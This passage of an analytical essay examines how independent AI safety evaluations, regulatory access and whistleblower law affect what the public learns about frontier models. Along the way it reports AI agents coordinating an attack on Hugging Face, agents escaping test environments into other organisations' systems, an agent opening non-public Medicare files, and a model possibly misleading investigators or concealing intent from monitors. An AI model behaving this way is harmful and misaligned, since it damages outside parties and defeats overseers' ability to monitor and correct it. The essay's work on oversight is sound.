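Now suppose that the company may commission three independent evaluations and release only a clean one. All three evaluators find the fault in an unsafe model with a probability of 0.7³, or 34.3 per cent. In the other 65.7 per cent of cases, the company has at least one clean report to publish. A safe model almost always gets at least one, so the chance becomes:

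P(unsafe | one clean report released) = (0.20 × 0.657) / (0.20 × 0.657 + 0.80 × 0.9999) ≈ 14%

Readers see the same document in both cases, but it is much weaker evidence in the second.

| What the company does | Chance that the model is unsafe after a clean report |
|---|---|
| Commissions one evaluation, which the evaluator is certain to publish | 7.3% |
| Commissions one evaluation and publishes it only if it is clean | 7.3% |
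| Commissions three and releases one clean report | 14.1% |
| Commissions ten and releases one clean report | 19.5% |
| Commissions three and publishes all of them, and all are clean | 0.8% |

With ten attempts, a clean report is almost worthless, since the chance that the model was unsafe was already 20 per cent before anyone tested it. A veto over a single evaluation does not weaken a clean report, because the company would have published that report anyway. But the veto lets the company withhold warnings from the public. In this example, the evaluator finds the fault in 140 unsafe models, and the company could keep all of those findings secret.

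The calculation assumes that the evaluators make their mistakes independently, but evaluators who use the same public tests will tend to miss the same faults. If all three always agreed, the company would gain nothing by commissioning three, and the chance would return to 7 per cent. But three published clean reports would also be no stronger evidence than one. Readers therefore need to know whether the evaluators who reported favourably used different methods.

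Companies can have the same effect without hiring anyone else, by having one evaluator test several versions or settings and publishing the best result.

### When silence is informative

Suppose the public knows that a company commissioned one evaluation, that the evaluator has finished, and that the company publishes only clean reports. If no report appears, the evaluator must have found a fault. With the same invented numbers, out of 1,000 models this happens to 140 unsafe ones and 40 safe ones, so the chance that the model is unsafe rises from 20 per cent to 78 per cent.

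If the public doesn't know whether a model was evaluated, the lack of a published report is only weak evidence about its safety. Suppose companies have only one model in ten evaluated, and their choice doesn't depend on whether the model is safe. Of 1,000 models, 918 would have no published report, 900 because nobody evaluated them and 18 because the company withheld the evaluation. Among the models without a report, 194 would be unsafe, or 21 per cent, so the lack of a report barely changes the chance that a model is unsafe.

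A company could let readers know when a report is missing by announcing each evaluation before it begins, with the evaluator's name and the expected date of the report. If the model's existence is still secret, the company could publish a hash of the announcement and reveal the text when it releases the model. This would take little effort and would not expose any technical secrets. It would also put pressure on the company to publish bad results, because people would ask where the report was.

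### What happened to unfavourable drug trials

Researchers have been able to measure these problems in medicine, because drug companies can't hide every unfavourable trial from the regulator. Companies must register all the trials they intend to use to get a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes its own assessment of the results. Researchers can then compare the FDA's assessment with what appeared in journals.

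In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared US Food and Drug Administration records of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, with more than 12,000 patients, against the published results. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives their findings.

| FDA's assessment | Trials | Published | Published as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 14 | 11 |

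A doctor who read only the journals would have found 94 per cent of the trials positive, while the FDA judged 51 per cent positive. The drugs' effect also looked 32 per cent larger in the published trials.

Missing trials were only part of the problem. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that two-thirds of the bupropion trials were unpublished, while all the fluoxetine (Prozac) trials were published. The effect of fluoxetine was still 10 per cent smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, because some articles had reported their results selectively.

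*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* extended the comparison to 105 trials. Ten negative trials were reported as positive in journals because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or changed the main outcome, and nobody could have discovered this from the articles alone.

Other researchers have examined the contracts. In 2006 Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues published a study of 44 protocols, the plans written before a trial, for industry-sponsored trials approved in 1994 and 1995. According to *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, 91 per cent of the protocols restricted the researchers' right to publish, and none of the resulting articles mentioned this. *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* gives a similar figure, 41 out of 44, from Gøtzsche's team for Danish trials approved in 2004. In a larger sample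 from Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 86 per cent of 456 protocols let the sponsor review or block publications.

These studies don't prove that the contracts caused the missing results. Gøtzsche and colleagues counted the contracts' restrictions but not how often sponsors used them. Turner and colleagues showed that unfavourable results went missing, but this may be partly because researchers and journal editors lost interest in them. Together, the studies show that sponsors often had the power to influence publication, that readers were seldom told, and that the published record was much too favourable.

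### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Like a drug company whose drug is being tested, an AI company that invites an evaluator supplies the product, benefits from a good result and often has rights over the text. This probably makes some published AI evaluations more favourable, but the size of the effect can't be inferred from medicine.

Some differences favour AI evaluations. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, whereas a patient can't find out alone whether an antidepressant works better than a placebo. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Some AI evaluators also disclose their terms, which none of the articles in Gøtzsche's older sample did.

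Two other differences make AI evaluations harder to trust than drug trials. A drug trial normally has a main outcome, chosen in advance, that readers can compare with the published one. Many AI evaluations are open-ended, so readers are less likely to notice that something has been left out. Drug researchers also often work for universities that can refuse bad terms. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* describes a 2004 survey of 107 American medical schools, in which about 85 per cent said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. A small organisation that needs access to one company's models has less power to refuse such terms.

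The most important difference is that AI evaluations have no complete list like the FDA's list of trials, which let Turner and colleagues count 23 unpublished trials. Without such a list, nobody can count the unpublished AI evaluations.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with this conclusion but disputes some of the reasoning.

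Anthropic had run the tests. METR judged the company's argument and drew on its own earlier measurements of Claude, but ran no new experiments for the review. It had about ten weeks, which is long for the field. Anthropic gave it both the full and redacted versions of the report, some samples of test data and a critique by Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR found that they were fairly small and that the public version marked each one in place. The redactions covered how Anthropic filters data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and thought the public would gain little from them.

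Only one group of redactions was important to METR's own conclusions. It concerned how much more computation, adjusted for improvements in method, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold the figures, and persuaded the company to tell readers that it had shared an estimate with METR. For this part of the argument, readers depend on METR's judgement of an estimate that METR couldn't verify directly.

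METR tried to check some of what Anthropic told it. It gave the company a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests. It then asked to interview employees who had not read the company's answers. By the time of the review it had interviewed only one volunteer, who did not substantially contradict those answers, but one person is too few to rule out a problem that only another team knew about.

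METR's questions about training were more productive. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads the text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction suggests that Anthropic was answering honestly, but it also shows that a company's first answer can be wrong, which is a reason to worry about the answers that nobody followed up.

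Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication but made no changes. Readers can be fairly confident that the redactions did not hide a serious objection known to METR, and that Anthropic's evidence, if accurate, supports its conclusion. They can be less confident that the tests would have revealed sabotage, because METR thought the model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning text. The review's length and documents resemble those of an AAL-2 audit, but such an audit would also repeat some of the company's tests.

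For a later report on Opus 4.6, METR published separate reviews of the version it received in February 2026 and the one it received in March, and explained the differences. It recommends that readers use the first. This lets them see which problems the company dealt with only after an outsider pointed them out.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research both posted reports on this incident in August 2026, but they describe a single investigation by the same three people. Redwood Research's post summarizes the joint report. OpenAI's own report drew partly on their work, so it is not fully independent confirmation either.

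The investigators depended on OpenAI for their records. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the attack, which could have missed agents with a less obvious role. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen simply because the agent had used the agents' main message board. The sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI also provided a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

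METR tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and trying to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. This is a good check because, to hide certain agents, a company would also have had to remove their messages from the board.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | METR's analysis of the records |
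| The transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board | METR's random sample |
| OpenAI had not edited the transcripts | OpenAI's word, though METR saw no sign of editing |
| METR was not missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's word, plus one transcript |
| The agents had not altered the board before OpenAI copied it | METR thought this likely but couldn't rule out changes |

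The investigators could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted its files. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their assignment was to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so the report is not evidence either way on those points.

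There was also too much material for three people to read. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do much of the analysis, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Sol made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, and in one summary it played down how deceptive an agent had been. METR can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let confidential transcripts leave its systems or bring the other model inside them.

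The report's most damaging findings are also its most credible. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, but it let the investigators describe hundreds of agents working together on an attack. The reassuring findings warrant more caution. For example, the team saw no sign that agents had erased their own records, but a successful erasure might have left none.

### ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra

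ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, uses its Standard harness to compare all companies' models under the same conditions. With this harness, the model must choose which notes to carry forward, and ARC Prize can read them. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features designed by OpenAI that keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

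| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best of six. This hardly matters for the Provider Adapter, where all six are close together. On the Standard harness the scores vary widely, so anyone who quotes 62.7 per cent should also mention that the model ran at maximum effort.

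The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with another company's model, and the higher one shows what customers might achieve with OpenAI's features. OpenAI gave only the higher score, 99.9 per cent, near the start of its launch announcement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people then compared this figure with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

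OpenAI had a reasonable argument for using its own settings. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, the Standard harness had made OpenAI's earlier model look much weaker than it was. But for the same reason, it is unfair to compare Astra with those settings on to Sol with them off.

ARC Prize does well on independence, since it wrote the games, ran the tests and published the lower score beside the higher one. In the launch announcement, OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt praising Astra, but ARC Prize also said it was not claiming that the model was artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize did not say in its post who paid for the runs, which cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, or whether OpenAI could review the text.

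The secret evidence here is the reasoning that the Provider Adapter keeps. ARC Prize can confirm that Astra completed the games, because the moves are visible. It can't read the hidden reasoning to find out what the model remembered between moves, or how much of the extra 37 points came from that memory rather than from condensing the conversation. OpenAI could let ARC Prize read the reasoning in confidence, or run the games with only one of the two features switched on.

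## What the law makes companies show, and to whom

OpenAI can decide whether ARC Prize may read its model's hidden reasoning, and frontier AI companies have the same choice over most of what outside experts ask to see. But the European Union and some American states now require companies to disclose certain information. Regulators can demand the most, experts they appoint may see nearly as much but must keep it secret, and the public gets summaries.

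| | Regulators receive | Outside experts receive | The public receives | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, answers to questions and access to the model | The access the regulator obtains for them, if it appoints them | A summary of the training content | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | An unredacted report on each model, and incident reports | Access before and after release, if the company selects them | A shortened report, where the risks make one necessary | No separate fine, but the regulator can use its powers under the Act |
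| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing | A safety framework and a report on each new model, both with redactions | A penalty of up to $1 million |

### Europe's power to look inside a model

The AI Act covers companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) distinguishes four things these companies must produce: documentation for the authorities, information for businesses that build the model into their own products, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. More sensitive information goes to fewer people, who must keep it confidential. A songwriter who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her songs can read only the summary, while an official can ask for the records behind it.

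Until recently, European officials, like scientists, could examine companies' AI models only when invited. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to a cybersecurity model, but the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could engage with companies only informally until 2 August. After that date it could compel them, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

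Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a company to provide its documentation and anything else needed to judge whether the company is complying. Under Article 92, the AI Office can examine the model itself if this information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such an examination would work. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, and for the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. The access can include everything the company's own employees have. METR's team at Anthropic, by comparison, has near-employee access but can't see details of the model's architecture.

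The Commission can also make a company switch off any logs that would record what the examiners do. This helps keep the company from learning an evaluator's secret test questions, a problem engineers have tried to solve with secure enclaves. A legal order is cheaper than an enclave and works on a model of any size, but someone still has to confirm that the logs are off.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently refuses access, ignores a request or gives misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also block a model's release before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

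The Commission's powers are greater than those of any outside evaluator, but they are new. In December 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic about the year's most serious incidents. The right to inspect a model's weights is useful only if the Commission has people who know what to look for, and most such people work for AI companies or for evaluators who depend on those companies.

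### What an appointed expert may do and say

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's conditions.

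The rule on contracts could make it hard to appoint the best-qualified people. METR and Apollo Research, for example, know OpenAI's models well because they have worked under agreements with the company. The regulation treats such agreements as a factor to weigh, not an automatic bar. This seems sensible, because a strict bar would leave the Commission with experts who had never had inside access to a frontier model.

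Article 78 of the Act requires appointed experts to keep what they learn confidential. Recital 167, an official explanation of the Act's purpose, extends this duty to everyone involved in applying the law and mentions trade secrets, public security and the integrity of legal proceedings. The implementing regulation gives experts no right to publish their findings. A neuroscientist appointed by the Commission could therefore have far more access to Claude than Dehaene and Naccache had, but much less freedom to write about it.

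The Commission scrutinises claims of secrecy more closely than is usual under confidentiality agreements. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require a company to justify each claim, supply a redacted version of the document and briefly describe every passage it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a passage if the claim is wrong or there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company first gets a week to object, and the Commission must give reasons if it still wants to disclose the passage.

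This procedure should discourage companies from calling everything a secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the Act's transparency duties by claiming that even a system's basic functions are proprietary. But the procedure applies only once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, and someone who just wants to read a company's file can't use it to demand a copy.

### The code of practice

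The Act gives little detail on how companies should manage the most serious risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives more detail for companies that choose to sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

Signatories give the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models by the time they release it. They may redact it only where national security law requires. The report must contain all the test results that matter for understanding the model's risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five examples will often miss an uncommon fault. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of ten, there is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that five random answers all look normal. With 50 answers, the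 chance falls to about half a per cent, so the AI Office should use its right to ask for more.

The company sends the report to notify the AI Office and does not need its permission to release the model. It can release the model on the day it sends the report, and if the AI Office agrees, it can send the full version up to 15 business days later. The company publishes a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information from that summary.

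Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search. After release, signatories must give a sufficient number of evaluators free access to the strongest version on sale, its reasoning text, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company selects these evaluators but must publish its criteria, so a rejected applicant can at least compare the decision with them.

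Evaluators with this access after release get better publication terms than OpenAI's supplier contract offers. The company may not take legal action against them or close their accounts over their tests or publications if the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. It may not delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because the findings would make an attack easier.

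These protections appear only in the part of the code about monitoring models after release. The part about tests before release requires evaluators to protect confidential information but sets no limit on how long a company can delay publication. An evaluator who finds a fault a week before launch may still depend on the contract to determine when they can publish it. The company must report the relevant test results to the AI Office, but it includes the evaluator's own report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If the AI Office suspects that the evaluator's account differs from the company's, it can ask for the evaluator's report under Article 91.

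The code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. A consulting firm with thousands of clients could run a joint venture with an AI company without depending on it, while a small non-profit with one large client might fail the test. The code also calls for "suitable conflict of interest policies", which the AI Office could cite to ask about joint ventures.

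### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by then.

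One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks.

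These requests concerned models, so Article 91 required the suppliers to answer, even though the title "Simple request for information" made answering sound optional. Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company need not answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply.

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission soon followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with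 the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, regulators could have no say over any company's model during the months when only its staff use it, which is also when outsiders know least about it.

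### American state laws

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new or substantially changed model, and state whether outside evaluators were involved. A system card can meet this requirement. Companies don't have to publish their contracts with evaluators, so readers may learn that an outsider tested the model but not who could have blocked the findings.

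Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full text for five years, which could let a prosecutor later compare the two versions. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, and much less than the maximum European fine.

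California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't obtain them under the state's freedom-of-information law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but must first consider the risk to the company's trade secrets. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), from 2027 the Office will publish an annual report that combines the incidents and removes the names. Readers could not tell from such a report whether the incidents came from one company or several.

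The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that it intended the law to increase transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. The law does not create an appointed auditor. Illinois's SB 315 does provide for audits, starting in 2028. Whether the public benefits from them will depend on who selects the auditors and how much of their reports people can read.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety plans and to report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that they occurred. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

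### Promises and investigations in Washington

No federal law requires these disclosures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without being fined, though it would risk embarrassment.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to hand over documents. It can also act against deceptive claims, which could include a false statement about a product's safety. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating several AI companies. But the FTC generally keeps the documents it obtains confidential during an investigation, so outside scientists learn nothing from them unless the case leads to a public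 complaint or settlement.

### Twelve weeks before Australia was told

The rules on reporting incidents are meant to get warnings to the authorities quickly.

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure (EU code) | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (EU code) | 5 days |
| A death (EU code) | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights (EU code) | 15 days |
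| Critical safety incident (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Safety incident (New York, from 2027) | 72 hours |

Each deadline begins when the company learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, not when the incident happens. A case from Australia shows how much difference this can make.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. On 6 October OpenAI answered questions about the incident at a parliamentary hearing.

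Unless Australian officials noticed the intrusion themselves, they would not have known during those twelve weeks to check which files the agent had opened, close the route it had used, or warn anyone whose information was in the files. Evidence can also disappear in that time, because many organisations delete access logs after a few weeks or months.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. It went unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, depending on which day in August OpenAI discovered it, and OpenAI then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A five-day deadline like the one in the European code would have shortened only the time OpenAI took to report. To discover such incidents sooner, a company would have to monitor its agents better or let someone else look through its records.

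METR, an outside team, examined OpenAI's records that summer for its Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI had limited the investigation to events from 26 June onwards. The Medicare incident had happened eight days before that date. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the date to exclude the incident, and the investigators already had plenty to read. Still, they might have found it if they had been free to search the earlier records.

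The laws of Europe and California would have done little to help Australia. Signatories to the European code report to European authorities, and California's law also directs reports to the regulator, not to the foreign government whose files the agent opened. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic harm, though it includes some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. An agent's reading of private health files might not qualify. A company can still tell the victim, and a good incident law would require it to.

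### When the public interest overrides a trade secret

An employee or outside expert might learn of a danger that the company has not reported. US and EU trade-secret laws both address this situation, but in different ways.

In the United States, federal law bars companies from suing anyone under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This protection covers every individual, including contractors and visiting scientists, but it does not cover telling a newspaper. It also may not cover reports of dangers that break no law. If a scientist discovers that a model gives dangerous advice about insulin doses, but no law forbids the company to sell such a model, her report may not concern a "violation". The immunity also applies only to trade-secret claims,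 so the company might still sue her for breaking her contract, although a court might refuse to enforce the contract against an honest report to the authorities.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive has a wider exception. It covers someone who reveals "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest, and it lets them tell people other than officials. Article 78 of the AI Act refers to the same exception, so information the Commission holds isn't absolutely confidential either. The scientist's case would be stronger in Europe, since selling a model despite a known danger might count as misconduct even if it is legal. But she would have to persuade a court of that after the company had sued her.

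### Who can report a danger despite a confidentiality agreement

Whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation and lawsuits. California's SB 53 bars frontier AI companies from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Luskin (2025), in *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, calls the law a step forward because it gives employees a secure channel for their concerns.

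SB 53's main weakness is that it protects so few people. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who finds evidence of a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking. Independent contractors and outside scientists are not employees, so SB 53 does not protect them.

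The EU's whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, cover far more people. They protect employees, the self-employed, volunteers, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. They also protect former workers, the group that OpenAI threatened in its old exit agreements. Someone who reasonably believes they need to reveal confidential information to report a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblowers can go directly to the authorities, and the AI Office has launched its own whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. They can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

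| Person | SB 53 | US trade-secret immunity | EU whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who works on catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee in another job | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paid outside evaluator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unpaid scientist whom the company invited | No | Yes | Probably |
| Member of the public who tests the product | No | Yes, but rarely has a secret to reveal | No |

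The EU whistleblower directive partly covers an invited scientist. It applies to people who learn of a breach through their work and could suffer retaliation in that setting. A university professor who comments on a company's draft paper is working, even without a fee, and the company could retaliate by cutting off her access. But the company could argue that she never worked for it, and the rules are new enough that she can't be sure of winning. The national laws implementing the directive also differ.

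A company could sign the code of practice without adopting a policy of not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information from work done for the company. The code lists non-retaliation as only one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture", and the examples are joined by "and/or".

In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the gap by protecting both employees and independent contractors who report AI dangers and violations. An unpaid adviser might still have to prove that she counted as a contractor. That is another reason for the confidentiality agreement to name an authority she can contact, since her protection then won't depend on how a judge classifies her role.

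### Who checks the regulators?

Confidential oversight has advantages. A regulator can demand weights, training records and unredacted test results that no company would publish, some of which would be dangerous to make public. Companies may also report problems sooner if they know the details will stay private. In July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their agents' attacks before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A government that hears early can warn other victims while the company fixes the fault.

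But regulators make mistakes and come under pressure. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that the planned proceedings could increase tensions with the United States. If the Commission closed its inquiry next spring without a fine, outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies' answers had been satisfactory or the Commission had given in to pressure, because neither the questions nor the answers are public.

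Regulators also rely heavily on what companies tell them. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several European non-profits and scientists point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including, for example, figures for computing power and test results. Confidentiality worsens this weakness because outside scientists who would notice an implausible figure never see it.

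Medicine provides the best evidence that a well-informed regulator is not enough. The FDA knew about the unfavourable antidepressant trials all along, but doctors and patients learned how misleading the journals were only after independent researchers obtained the agency's records.

For AI, the law should therefore let regulators see almost everything and give the public enough to judge the regulators' work. Officials could publish the name of each company they question, the subject, whether the company answered in time, and the reason for closing a case. They could also publish the short descriptions of redacted passages that the Commission can already demand. None of this would help a competitor build a better model or an attacker break into one. Officials may be justified in delaying publication briefly while a fault remains unrepaired, but not for years.

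A company that faces a fine from the Commission can name outside lawyers and technical experts to read the unredacted file. They may not be employees of the company or share what they read, and they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation. Under these rules, the only outside experts who can currently read such a file are those the accused company has hired. For questions that a summary can't answer, the Commission could give independent scientists access to closed files on similar terms and let them publish their conclusions after a check for genuine secrets.
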